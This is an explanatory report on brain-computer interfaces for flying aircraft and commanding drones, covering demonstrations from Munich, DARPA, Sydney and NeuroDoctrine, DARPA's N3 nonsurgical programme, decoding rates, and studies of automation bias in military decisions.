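Haufe's drivers had accepted beforehand the goal of avoiding a collision, and the researchers had told them to brake when they saw the brake lights. A system that acts on their brain signals therefore helps them do something they have already chosen to do. Even so, Blankertz and colleagues warn that a driver may start to brake and then realise it would be better to steer around the obstacle.

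Some military tasks are similar. A pilot who is about to hit the ground wants to pull up, and a crew under missile attack wants to shoot the missile down. If the early signal is reliable enough, acting on it would serve a purpose the person chose in advance. But these tasks are also the easiest to automate, and automatic systems do not need to wait for a brain signal.

Suppose a man at a checkpoint reaches into his coat. A soldier raises a rifle and begins to squeeze the trigger, then sees that the man is holding a phone. A detector that fired the rifle half a second earlier would have correctly detected the soldier preparing to shoot, but it would have killed a man the soldier was about to spare. The experiments on drivers and button-pressers were civilian and did not involve a trigger or aircraft controls, so they cannot show how often this would happen, but they do show that preparing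 to move is different from deciding to go through with it.

Early signals could still be useful for actions a machine can undo, such as turning a drone towards a likely target. Blankertz and colleagues suggest tightening the seat belts before a possible crash, which does little harm if the driver doesn't need it.

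## Flying simulators and several drones by brain signals

A driver in an emergency only has to brake, but a pilot has to keep correcting the aircraft's course, and someone in charge of several drones may need to give them a long series of different orders. Researchers and companies have shown that people can do both with brain signals. In some demonstrations the user steered the aircraft, while in others the user picked tasks from a short list and software carried them out.

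### Seven people in a Munich flight simulator

In 2014, engineers in Munich tested brain control of a flight simulator with seven people, one of whom had no cockpit experience. According to Worldcrunch, they wore EEG caps and steered by concentrating on their left or right hand, which changes the brain's rhythms in ways software can recognise. TUM's *Using thoughts to control airplanes* (2014) reports that one person followed eight out of ten target headings to within 10 degrees. Several managed a landing approach in poor visibility, and one landed within a few metres of the runway's centreline.

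The engineers' own paper, *Applying Brain Machine Interfaces to Aircraft Control* (Fricke and Holzapfel, 2014), reports that some of the pilots had no control, while others did surprisingly well. Software also did much of the flying. The brain signal set only how fast the aircraft turned, a filter removed excessive commands, and the flight controller limited the bank angle to 30 degrees. Without that limit, every pilot would have tipped the aircraft into a dangerous position at least once.

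The paper also gives figures for speed, which matters most to the military argument. A brain interface avoids the delay of moving an arm and a control stick, but processing the EEG added a delay of up to a second, several times what the interface saves by bypassing the hand. A fighter flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres in a second. The better pilots coped by working out their next command early, which made flying harder work.

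Fricke and Holzapfel add that such interfaces rarely identify the user's intention more than 80 per cent of the time. By the usual formula for information rate, a choice between left and right at 80 per cent accuracy conveys about 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect signal.

A control stick also gives pilots feedback. It gets harder to move as the load on the aircraft increases, which warns them against pulling too hard. A brain interface provides no such warning. The Munich tests belonged to a European project called Brainflight, whose members designed a suit with 16 vibrating pads to replace some of this feedback. They finished by flying a real drone. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, on the European Commission's research site, says the flight produced "good results" but gives no figures.

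Fricke and Holzapfel thought that brain-controlled flight might become a reality only "in the far future". They expected EEG to be used sooner to detect whether a pilot was drowsy or had noticed a warning.

### Implants and the F-35 simulator

Jan Scheuermann, who is paralysed from the neck down, let surgeons place two pea-sized implants on her brain in 2012 so that she could control a robotic arm for a DARPA project. In early 2015 DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, revealed that Scheuermann had also flown a simulator of the F-35 fighter. *This Woman Flew an F-35 Simulator with Her Mind* (McGarry, 2015) quotes Prabhakar explaining that Scheuermann, who was not a pilot, thought about controlling the aircraft directly instead of imagining a joystick.

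In *Flight simulation using a Brain-Computer Interface*, Kryger, Wester and colleagues (2017) recorded from two arrays of 96 electrodes in the part of a volunteer's brain that controls movement. Over six sessions they tried different aircraft, views and control settings until they found what worked best. They judged success by watching whether she could carry out manoeuvres, hold a course and avoid dives, spins and crashes. By the end she could do so with both a simulated jet and a simulated propeller plane. They described the result as a proof of concept, a smaller claim than the headlines made, and suggested that flying might become a new pastime for disabled people.

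In 2017, Breaking Defense mentioned the simulator flight as part of one option for helping people keep up with missiles and cyber warfare. The experiment does not support that use, because checking whether the aircraft spun or crashed does not show whether someone reacts faster through an implant than with a control stick. Scheuermann could not use a stick, so the interface restored an ability that an able-bodied pilot already has.

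In 2018 DARPA described a test with more aircraft. According to 311 Institute, which drew on a report in Defense One, a volunteer with an implant had steered one simulated aircraft in 2016 while keeping two others in formation. Autopilots can hold a formation by measuring and correcting their distance from the lead aircraft. If software did that here, the volunteer was steering one aircraft while the other two followed it, although people often describe the test as one person flying three jets by thought.

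In 2017 DARPA also sent signals from another simulated aircraft to the brain of a paralysed volunteer, Nathan Copeland, who felt a tingling in his hand when the aircraft needed to turn. According to Fighter Sweep, Justin Sanchez, who ran DARPA's biological technologies office, said that signals from aircraft could let the user's brain "perceive the environment". The tingling indicated only a need to turn, which is far less than perceiving an air battle and closer to what Brainflight's vibrating suit was meant to do without surgery.

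Researchers led by Matthew Willsey at the University of Michigan later achieved the most demanding piloting by brain signals. A paralysed man flew a virtual drone through an obstacle course by trying to move his fingers, and DroneXL (2025) highlights the system's ability to distinguish simultaneous commands. This let him climb and turn at the same time, which the Munich pilots could not do. He took part in BrainGate2, a clinical trial that began in 2009 and, as ZME Science notes, aims to restore movement and communication to people with paralysis. The experiment shows that implants can carry enough information for real steering, but they require brain surgery.

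### Four robots and a robot dog

At Arizona State University, Panagiotis Artemiadis worked on steering groups of machines with EEG. Fortune's *Mind-Controlled Drones Are Coming, Researcher Says* (2017) presented the work as a step towards brain-controlled drones. In a 2016 demonstration, a user wearing a cap with 128 electrodes controlled up to four small robots. The user thought about what the whole group should do, such as spread out, and software worked out where each robot should go. Brain signals vary, so the researchers had to recalibrate the system daily.

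In 2023, the University of Technology Sydney took a different approach with the Australian Army, using brain signals to direct a robot dog. Soldiers wore an augmented-reality headset that showed several squares, each flickering at its own rate and standing for a command, such as a place to walk to. When someone looks at a light that flickers ten times a second, the visual part of the brain responds at the same rate, so EEG can show which square the person is looking at. The robot dog then walked to the chosen place by itself.

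UTS says that Australia's Defence Innovation Hub funded the project and that the scalp sensors use graphene, an extremely thin film, so they don't need the wet gel of a laboratory cap. The researchers reported up to 94 per cent accuracy and said a user could select one of nine commands within two seconds. If both figures hold at once, each selection conveys about 2.7 bits, or 1.3 bits per second. That rate is higher than most EEG devices achieve, but only about a quarter of a computer mouse's.

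Some "mind-controlled" drones rely partly on other parts of the body. Duan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Quadcopter Flight Control Using a Non-invasive Multi-Modal Brain Computer Interface*, flew a real drone through a gate with four EEG commands. Imagined movements sent it forward to the left or right, and flickering lights made it rise or fall. The user blinked to switch between the two pairs. The company Upside Down Labs published a cheap design in 2026 that combines brain, muscle and eye signals, and DroneXL (2026) describes the pilot steering by flexing an arm or moving an eye. Muscle and eye signals are much stronger than EEG, so they may well provide most of the control.

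### NeuroDoctrine's three drones

In late September 2026 an operator in Manchester flew three small commercial drones with both hands in his pockets. He wore a headband that read EEG from the back of the head, over the visual part of the brain. The flight took place at a summit organised by NeuroDoctrine, the start-up that makes the headband. Its founder, Zied Tayeb, told National Defense magazine that calibrating the headband for a new person takes about six hours.

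NeuroDoctrine's website claims 98 per cent accuracy, a delay of less than 300 milliseconds and more than 500 systems per operator. The company has published no test data for these figures, according to Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty* (2026). NeuroDoctrine has not named a customer or said how many people have used the headband. Its advisers include a former science director of US Special Operations Command and a retired American general who led NATO's land forces. Their involvement suggests the company understands military buyers, but it does not show that the headband works.

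Tayeb argues that people cannot trust fully autonomous systems with weapons, and that people learn during a battle while robots do not. These are reasons to keep a human in charge, but not to connect that human to the drones through a headband instead of a handset.

The accuracy and delay figures are hard to interpret without more detail. If the user chooses among eight commands, 98 per cent of choices are correct, and a new choice is possible every 300 milliseconds, the headband would convey about 9 bits per second. That would be a remarkable advance for EEG, at seven times the rate of the Sydney headset and close to the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour as a whole. But the 300 milliseconds might cover only the software's processing time after it has collected enough signal, and 98 per cent is much less impressive if there are only two commands.

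Even at 98 per cent accuracy, one command in 50 is wrong. If an operator gave an order every ten seconds, the system would misread about seven of the 360 given each hour. Asking for each command twice would catch most of these mistakes but double the time. The 98 per cent figure may not cover false alarms. Nexithon Technologies points out that a weapon can tolerate almost no errors of this kind, and considers it more important for operators to know when the system is likely to misread them than for commands to arrive quickly.

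| Demonstration | Interface | Preparation | What the user controlled | What software did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, 2014 | EEG cap, seven users | Fitting gel electrodes | Rate of turn | Filtered commands and limited banking |
| Scheuermann, disclosed 2015 | Two implants, one user | Surgery and six sessions of adjustment | Course of one simulated aircraft | Scaled and limited commands |
| Arizona State, 2016 | EEG cap with 128 electrodes | Daily calibration | Behaviour of up to four robots as a group | Moved each robot |
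| DARPA, described 2018 | Implant, one user | Surgery | One simulated aircraft, with two in formation | Possibly held the formation |
| Sydney, 2023 | Dry EEG headset | Calibration for each session | One of nine commands | Walked the robot dog to its destination |
| NeuroDoctrine, 2026 | Dry EEG headband | About six hours per person | Choice of preset task | Flew the three drones |

### How one person can command 500 drones

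NeuroDoctrine's operator starts a preset task that each drone's autopilot carries out, rather than steering the drones himself. Engineers call this *shared control*. It suits a slow and unreliable signal because the autopilot makes the hundreds of small corrections that keep a drone in the air, and the person only has to choose what it should do next.

Suppose an operator has eight commands, such as take off, land, hold position, return, search, follow, spread out and close up. Choosing one conveys log₂8 = 3 bits, whether the order goes to one drone or a radio passes it on to 500. A person with eight buttons could command just as many drones, so the claim of 500 systems per operator is mainly about autopilots and radio links.

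The number of drones starts to matter when the operator wants to command just one of them. Picking out one drone from 500 takes log₂500, or about 9 bits, on top of the 3 bits for the command. At the Sydney headset's rate of 1.3 bits per second, those 12 bits would take about nine seconds. If the operator saw a single drone heading for a school bus, the quickest remedy with the headset would be to stop all 500, which takes 3 bits and a little over two seconds. On a touch screen, the operator could tap the drone's symbol and then a stop button in about two seconds, without stopping the other 499.

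The available commands limit the operator's authority as much as the speed of the signal does. Someone who can choose only "search" or "return" cannot tell the drones to search everywhere except the hospital, however fast the headband works. An engineer could add that command, but somebody would have to think of it beforehand. In this respect, a brain-controlled swarm depends on decisions made in advance almost as much as a swarm without a headband does.

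### Voice, displays and ordinary controllers

Plain speech handles exceptions much better. In about eight seconds, an officer could say, "Send four drones to search the ridge north of the river, stay below a hundred metres and return by six." At roughly five bits a word, that sentence contains 100 bits, which the Sydney headset would need about 75 seconds to convey.

Until recently, software could not reliably turn such a sentence into instructions for drones, but language models have made this much more practical. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that adopts commercial technology, opened a $100 million prize challenge for software that would let commanders direct groups of drones in plain language. Speech also has drawbacks, since engine noise can drown it out, a hidden patrol may need to stay silent, and software may misinterpret an ambiguous order. The software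 can at least repeat the order back or show it on a map before the drones act.

Other companies are working on getting information to the pilot, which an EEG headband does not do. BAE Systems showed a prototype helmet at the Farnborough Airshow in July 2026, designed for fighter pilots who will also direct drones. *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (Sampson, 2026) describes how the helmet projects information from several sources onto the visor.

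Ordinary controllers have also gone further than brain interfaces. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to command a jet-powered drone in flight. In a 2021 DARPA exercise, one operator with a virtual-reality headset directed 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones, according to Raytheon, whose team built the system. The operator gave the swarm tasks and software divided up the work, as in Manchester. NeuroDoctrine's largest flight used ten drones, according to Nexithon Technologies.

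### Whether brain signals beat hands or voice

None of the flight and drone demonstrations shows an able-bodied operator doing better with a neural interface than with hands or voice. Most were not designed to test this comparison. The implant users were paralysed, and the researchers in Munich, Arizona and Sydney wanted to know whether brain control was possible at all.

*The Brain Is Faster than the Hand in Split-Second Intentions* reports the most relevant experiment. Seven people, five of them glider pilots, flew a simulated F-22 while magnetic sensors recorded their brain activity. In the harder of two tasks, they followed a river through the Grand Canyon and had to pull back on the stick whenever a sudden disturbance pushed the aircraft off course. They took 425 milliseconds on average to respond by hand. A classifier could detect the response from their brain activity after about 353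 milliseconds, or about 72 milliseconds sooner.

At 900 kilometres an hour, an aircraft travels 18 metres in 72 milliseconds, which could matter in a canyon. But the researchers analysed the recordings afterwards, so no aircraft recovered any sooner. The classifier was right in only about 73 per cent of cases, and sensors like these normally need a shielded room. The aircraft's own instruments could also have detected the disturbance without waiting for the pilot's brain to respond. The experiment supports the idea that brain signals can precede hand movements, but it does not show that a pilot would fly better with the interface switched on.

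A second experiment, reported in *Dual Passive Reactive Brain-Computer Interface*, tested pilots using a brain interface while flying. Twelve pilots in a moving simulator worked through checklists by looking at items on a screen, and EEG identified which item each pilot was looking at. When this was their only task, the system made no mistakes and took 1.6 seconds per item. When they also had to fly the aircraft and watch an anti-collision radar, accuracy was still 98.5 per cent, but the time rose to 2.5 seconds, about five times as long as a simple button choice.

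The same system also used EEG to check whether the pilots had noticed aircraft on the radar, and it simulated an automatic turn when they missed one. Fricke and Holzapfel expected this kind of use to come first. It makes more sense than replacing the button, because pilots cannot report what they haven't noticed.

Advocates of brain control could answer that a neural interface does not need to outperform manual control, since soldiers' hands are often busy. Tech.eu's *Cerebionics wants to turn human intent into commands for machines* (2026) describes a start-up that wants to help people whose hands, eyes or voice are already occupied. Shephard Media's *Could mind control drones be about to enter the battlefield?* reports that the British company Ultra has flown a drone by mental commands to promote a similar device for foot soldiers. Even a slow additional way to give commands might help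 a medic who must keep quiet while treating a casualty.

That channel would still take up some of the medic's attention. The Munich pilots said they had to concentrate hard to produce the right brain signals. Some watched the display of those signals so closely that they had trouble seeing the heading they were supposed to follow. Interfaces that depend on flickering lights occupy the eyes. Nexithon Technologies warns that the eyes tire over a long session and that movement disturbs dry electrodes, and a foot soldier moves a lot. A wristband that reads muscle signals, like the one Meta sells, would also leave the hands mostly free.

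## What DARPA's nonsurgical programme set out to build and what it delivered

The people who flew aircraft and drones with brain signals used either EEG, which conveys little information, or implants, which require surgery. DARPA launched the N3 programme to give healthy troops a headset as precise as an implant, hoping this would keep commanders involved in fast operations. The programme has ended, and none of its six teams has publicly shown a device that met the targets in a person.

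### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's programme page, *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology*, describes a portable device that can read from and write to 16 independent channels in 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue within 50 milliseconds. Each channel would cover roughly one cubic millimetre, which contains thousands of neurons, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*.

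| Requirement | What it would mean for a user |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | The user could send a command and feel a reply through the same device |
| 16 channels | Enough for simple choices, or for a crude sensation such as a pattern on a four-by-four grid of dots |
| 16 cubic millimetres | One device would serve a tiny part of the brain, so wider coverage would need several |
| 50 milliseconds | The equipment would add less delay than a blink, though the user would still need time to think |
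| Portable, with no surgery | A healthy soldier could wear it outside a laboratory |

In theory, 16 channels that are each on or off can form 2¹⁶, or 65,536, patterns. Each pattern would carry 16 bits, so sending a new one every 50 milliseconds would transmit 320 bits per second. Real channels would fall far short because the signals are noisy and neighbouring patches of brain are often active together. Caleb Kemere, an engineer on the Rice University team, expected early 16-channel devices to deliver "somewhat muddied perceptions", according to Rice University's *Feds fund creation of headset for high-speed brain link* (2019).

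These targets did not include a minimum information rate or a maximum error rate, so a device could meet all of them and still be worse than a keyboard for commanding a drone.

DARPA planned to spend four years on the work. Teams had one year to show that they could read and write through a skull, 18 months to test devices in living animals, and another 18 months to test them in people. Only teams that succeeded in one phase would go on to the next. DARPA wanted to finish with a military task, such as controlling drones or defending a network. Johns Hopkins APL planned to start with a prosthetic limb, move on to a drone swarm and end with a realistic cyber defence exercise.

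MIT Technology Review put N3's cost at $104 million, while Codon's *DARPA Neurotechnology*, a survey of the agency's brain research, gave a budget of at least $125 million. DARPA may have spent less, because much of the money depended on results. Battelle, a nonprofit research company, had a $20 million contract but received only $2 million for the first phase, according to Brody's *Battelle Awarded Contract by DARPA to Develop Non-Surgical Neurotech*. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) does not name N3, but an entry that closely matches its description totals about $43 million for 2018 to 2020, including money requested but not yet received.

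### Reading the brain through the skull

The skull scatters light and sound and blurs electrical signals. Tracking blood flow would also be too slow for N3's 50-millisecond limit, because the flow takes several hundred milliseconds to respond to brain activity, according to NYU's *Towards a Brain-Computer Interface*.

DARPA let teams deal with this either by keeping all their equipment outside the body or by being "minutely invasive", which meant putting tiny particles or genetic material into the brain without surgery. Battelle and Rice chose the minutely invasive approach. Carnegie Mellon University, Johns Hopkins APL, the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) and the company Teledyne stayed outside the body.

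The Johns Hopkins team looked for the tiny movements of brain tissue as it swells and contracts when its neurons fire. The tissue moves by only tens of nanometres, less than a thousandth of the width of a hair. The team's system shines an infrared laser at the tissue and combines the returning light with a second beam from the same laser. If the tissue rises by 30 nanometres, the light's round trip shortens by 60 nanometres. At a wavelength of about 1,300 nanometres, that shifts the returning wave by roughly a twentieth of a cycle, which changes the pattern the two beams make on a camera. Through a skull, the system would have to detect this shift amid light scattered by the scalp and bone, and distinguish it from the movement caused by each heartbeat.

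Rice's team planned to make active neurons look darker. A modified virus would carry a gene into the neurons, which would then produce a protein that absorbs light when they fire. Red and infrared light can pass through the skull, but most of it scatters back before reaching the brain. The detectors would therefore time individual photons and ignore those that returned too soon. A photon that travelled 2 centimetres deeper and came straight back would arrive about 0.2 billionths of a second later.

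Carnegie Mellon's team wanted to guide light with ultrasound. Sound compresses tissue as it passes, and compressed tissue bends light slightly more than the tissue around it, so a suitable pattern of sound can act as a temporary lens inside the head. In the university's *Wearable system to sense and stimulate the brain*, Maysam Chamanzar, who led this part of the project, describes the scattering of signals in tissue as one of the most fundamental challenges for nonsurgical devices.

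Teledyne's team set out to measure the brain's magnetic fields. In its sensors, a laser lines up the atoms in a small cell of gas. A magnetic field from the brain disturbs the atoms, which changes how much of the laser light gets through. The sensors do not need the extreme cooling that older ones did, so they can sit close to the scalp, where the field is strongest. But they still normally need a magnetically shielded room, so soldiers could not normally use them on the move.

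Battelle's team wanted to put particles among neurons to make the neurons' signals easier to detect. Thousands of the particles would fit across a human hair. Each has a magnetic core inside a shell that generates electricity when squeezed. The shell also changes shape in an electric field, so a neuron's field can make it press on the core and change the core's magnetism. A helmet would detect that change. The team planned to inject the particles into the bloodstream, pull them into the right part of the brain with a magnet, and draw them out again after use.

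### Writing to the brain

Battelle's particles would also write signals to the brain. A magnetic field from the helmet would make each particle's core press on its shell, producing a voltage that would make nearby neurons fire.

In Rice's method, a second gene would make neurons produce proteins that attach iron nanoparticles to their ion channels, the gates that let charged particles through. A magnetic field would heat the iron until the channels opened and the neuron fired. DARPA's Al Emondi imagined troops putting the equipment aside after their mission. With Rice's method they could take off the headset, but the genetic changes would probably remain.

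Carnegie Mellon's method combined two electric currents that alternate too rapidly for neurons to follow. Suppose that one alternates 2,000 times a second and the other 2,010 times. Where they overlap with equal strength, they add up to

cos(2πf₁t) + cos(2πf₂t) = 2 cos[π(f₁ − f₂)t] cos[π(f₁ + f₂)t]

where f₁ and f₂ are the two frequencies and t is time. The result is a rapid current that grows and fades ten times a second, and neurons can respond to this slower rhythm. The overlap can be deep inside the brain, leaving the tissue above it largely unaffected. Edward Boyden's group at MIT had already demonstrated the effect. Pulkit Grover, who led the Carnegie Mellon team, wanted to use hundreds of electrodes to steer the overlap from place to place.

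PARC's team combined ultrasound with a magnetic field. Ultrasound vibrates tissue, including the charged particles in its fluids. As those particles move, the magnetic field pushes the positive and negative ones in opposite directions, which creates a small electric current where the sound is focused. Teledyne's team planned to use ultrasound alone, because its pressure can change how readily neurons fire.

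In DARPA's descriptions, Johns Hopkins worked only on reading and PARC only on writing. Even if both had succeeded, someone would have had to combine their methods with other techniques to make the two-way device that was N3's goal.

### What the teams delivered

Rice's team gave the most detailed public account of its progress. In the first phase, it inferred the activity of lab-grown cells from light that had passed through a skull, and it stimulated other cells with magnetic fields. It also designed a prototype patch for imaging an artificial brain through 5 millimetres of artificial skull and switched certain behaviours on and off in genetically modified fruit flies, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Magnetism Plays Key Roles in DARPA Research to Develop Brain-Machine Interface*. The magazine reported that the magnetic stimulation had a time resolution close to 10 milliseconds.

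In the fly experiment that the Rice group published in 2022, the insects spread their wings about half a second after the magnetic field came on. That is about ten times N3's limit, although some of the time went on the wing movement itself.

Rice University's *Brain-to-brain communication demo receives DARPA funding* (2021) reported that DARPA had given the university's team another $8 million to test a complete system in rodents. The team's leader, Jacob Robinson, hoped to begin human tests as early as 2022. The team wanted to send a visual image from one person's brain to another's, initially to help blind patients. The team has not announced such a test.

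Battelle also entered the second phase (Battelle, 2020). It announced that its team had achieved precise reading and writing in the first phase, but the announcement included no measurements. The second phase would concentrate on writing, and tests in people would follow only if DARPA funded a third. No public record shows that this happened.

The Johns Hopkins team began with mice, and by 2019 it could detect neurons firing ten milliseconds after a mouse flicked a whisker. *Optical Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Development* (2021), published in the laboratory's own technical journal, called the technology for picking up signals "perhaps one of the weakest links" in brain interfaces.

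In November 2024, Johns Hopkins APL's *A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface* announced the team's main result. After several years of tests, the researchers had shown that brain tissue movement could serve as a signal of neural activity. David Blodgett, who led the project, said a nonsurgical interface would require both finding such a signal and recording it through the scalp and skull. The result addressed only the first task. *Label-Free Functional Imaging of Vagus Nerve Stimulation-Evoked Potentials at the Cortical Surface* describes another experiment with the same imaging system, in which the researchers shone the laser directly onto the exposed brain.

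There is no clear public evidence that the other three teams, Carnegie Mellon, PARC and Teledyne, reached the human phase. In August 2019, Carnegie Mellon's students were stimulating slices of mouse brain, before trying the same thing through a material that imitated the skull. Magnetics Magazine reported that all six teams had won second-phase funding, but the passage closely resembles DARPA's announcement of the original awards, so the magazine may have confused the two rounds of funding.

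A different Carnegie Mellon project did achieve a form of two-way communication without surgery. Global Neurology Academy's *Breakthrough Approach Enables Bidirectional BCI Functionality* (2024) describes how Bin He's laboratory combined EEG with focused ultrasound in 25 people. The ultrasound stimulated a part of the brain that processes visual movement, which helped users focus on the symbols they wanted to select. This made their choices easier to read, but it did not write information such as "the aircraft is an airliner" into their brains.

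DARPA's page for N3 now lists the programme as complete but gives no results. The most likely explanation is that no team met the full targets in people, since human trials usually leave some public trace and a university that had matched an implant without surgery would have strong reasons to announce it. A secret success is still possible. DARPA told Codon's writers that it was too busy to keep its project pages up to date, and the writers found that researchers with DARPA funding must ask permission before speaking to journalists.

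Some of N3's researchers are now developing devices that do require surgery. Robinson leads a project called Brain Mesh, according to Rice University's *Rice labs tapped for brain research by UK funding agency*. Surgeons would embed its implants, each about the size of a grain of rice, in the skull in a relatively low-risk operation, InnovationMap reports. Even so, ARIA, the British agency that funds Brain Mesh, argues in *Massively Scalable Neurotechnologies* that the complex surgery required for high-performance interfaces prevents them from reaching many people.

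Kenneth Shepard and Andreas Tolias, who were both on Rice's N3 team, helped develop a chip thin enough to slide between the brain and the skull. Columbia Engineering quotes Shepard comparing it to wet tissue paper. The chip can record from 1,024 channels at once, 64 times as many as N3 required. Shepard's implant work began under an earlier DARPA programme, so it was not a response to N3's difficulties. However, the chip shows how much more an interface can record from inside the skull.

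### How fast interfaces are now

Implants have improved quickly, although only about 50 people had them in late 2024, according to Johns Hopkins APL. One of the most successful users is a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons at the University of California, Davis placed 256 electrodes in his brain, and when he tries to speak, software turns the brain signals into text. By 2025 he had used the device at home for nearly two years, averaging about 56 words a minute. In tests, the software recognised more than 99 per cent of the words.

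| Way of producing text | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | About 150 |
| Fast typing | 120 |
| Implant that reads attempted speech | 56 |
| EEG with flickering symbols | About 12 |

At five bits a word, the implant conveys about 4.7 bits per second, compared with 10 for the fast typist and 12.5 for ordinary conversation. Zheng and Meister's higher figure of 39 for speech comes from a method that counts the information in syllables. The implant greatly helps someone who cannot speak clearly, but a healthy officer who used it instead of talking would communicate less than half as fast.

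Implants compare better with hand controls in pointing tasks. Neuralink's first volunteer reached 8 bits per second in a test of moving a cursor to squares on a grid and clicking them. The mouse reached 5 to 6 in the earlier comparison with a headband, and a game controller's thumbstick reached only about 1.5 in a 2009 experiment by Natapov, Castellucci and MacKenzie. These tests used different tasks and formulas, so they do not prove that the implant beats a mouse, but it is clearly in the same range. A game controller also has buttons, which send a command within milliseconds of being pressed, with very few errors.

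The fastest EEG systems use flickering symbols, as did the headset that directed the Australian robot dog. In 2015 Xiaogang Chen and colleagues in Beijing showed that a person could choose from 40 symbols at up to one a second. That is 5.3 bits per second if every symbol is equally likely. In ordinary English, where each letter carries about one bit, it is about 1 bit per second, or a tenth of the typist's rate.

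In 2024, Nanlin Shi and colleagues reported a much higher rate of 50 bits per second from EEG, using symbols that flickered in random patterns. People can look at only three or four places a second, so even someone choosing from 100 symbols would convey less than 27 bits per second. The figure is therefore better understood as a measure of how much a computer can learn from the brain's response to the flicker than of how fast someone could give orders.

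In 2025 Matt Angle's company Paradromics reported more than 200 bits per second from an implant in sheep, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The researchers played sounds to the sheep and identified those sounds from the brain signals. This shows that an implant can extract a lot of information from the brain, but the sheep were not choosing what to communicate, so the result does not challenge the estimate that people make deliberate choices at roughly 10 bits per second.

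A large number of electrodes does not guarantee a high information rate either. Precision Neuroscience makes a thin implant with 1,024 electrodes that rests on the surface of the brain. In an early test, it detected with almost 80 per cent accuracy whether a patient was trying to speak, according to Fierce Biotech's *Precision Neuroscience study explores 1st human recipients*. If speech and silence were equally likely, each judgement would convey less than 0.3 bits. The software learned from only four minutes of data, recorded during brain surgery, so the implant could probably do much better.

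Reading sentences from brain activity without surgery is still difficult. In 2025 researchers at Meta recorded the brain activity of 35 people as they typed sentences from memory. Their software got an average of 32 per cent of the characters wrong with magnetic sensors and 67 per cent wrong with EEG. The magnetic equipment filled a shielded room, and the volunteers were physically typing, so a keyboard would have recorded the sentences far more accurately.

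### How AI helps with decoding

Much of the recent progress comes from AI that can make sense of imperfect signals. In the Davis system, a neural network first estimates which speech sounds the man is trying to make. A language model then looks for a likely sentence that fits those sounds. The principle is

P(words | signals) ∝ P(signals | words) × P(words)

where the first term on the right measures how well the signals fit a sentence, and the second how likely the sentence was before the signals arrived.

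This works well for everyday conversation, where an unlikely sentence is usually a mistake, but it can fail when someone has a good reason to say something unexpected. Suppose an officer means "hold the west bridge". The brain signals fit "west" twice as well as "east", but the previous orders make "east" seem ten times as likely as "west". The decoder will choose "east" by odds of five to one. The officer could be shown the order to confirm it, but that would take time.

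Faster decoding is also less accurate, because later words help the software interpret earlier ones. In another experiment, the Davis researchers turned the same man's brain signals directly into an artificial voice with a delay of about 25 milliseconds. That was fast enough for him to change his intonation and interrupt people, but listeners understood only about 60 per cent of the words. A military interface would face the same trade-off between acting on each signal as it arrives and waiting for more evidence to make fewer mistakes.

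AI can also help people control a cursor or robotic arm by guessing what they want to do. In 2025 Jonathan Kao's group at the University of California, Los Angeles tested an AI assistant with four people wearing EEG caps. A paralysed participant hit 3.9 times as many cursor targets with the assistant, and could move blocks around a table with a robotic arm only with its help. The assistant used a camera to locate the blocks and had only a few likely goals to choose from. A commander's intention would be much harder to guess in a town with hundreds of vehicles and buildings.

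## Whether a person linked to the machine is still in control

Even if engineers build the headset that N3's teams did not, and it reads an officer's choice quickly and almost without error, that choice will still depend on what the targeting software has recommended. If the headset can also write to the brain, the choice will also depend on what the machine has made the officer see or feel. The assumption that the interface carries the officer's own judgement can therefore be false even when the hardware works perfectly.

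### How readily people accept a machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's bad advice.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied the second kind with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight grey pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot warned them that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its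 opinions were random.

The first experiment had 135 participants and the second had 423. When the robot disagreed with them, people reversed their answers in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. After the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance, in the second.

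The participants were civilians with only a brief memory to go on, and considering a second opinion when unsure is reasonable. Those who deferred to the robot had been less confident to begin with. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they could not find out that the robot was useless. Participants were less likely to change their minds after first identifying civilians than after first identifying enemies. But they had unlimited time for each answer, so time pressure did not cause their deference.

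The best military evidence is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 test of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. They did so in 14 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent for 702 civilians of similar age and education in a 2022 survey.

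The cadets were also much better at the task, answering correctly 77 per cent of the time in practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The civilians were barely doing better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues controlled statistically for individual differences and think military training probably helps, but they acknowledge that the experiment cannot prove it. Both groups changed their answers most often when the advice came from an AI that had supposedly been extensively tested.

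Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, presumably because people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Experience does not reliably protect people from this bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

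Kahn and colleagues also question a well-known military example, the early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to check targets from Lavender. They think these reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If so, the main failure was in the rules senior officers set, which a better connection between the operators and the software would not have changed.

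### In the loop but out of touch

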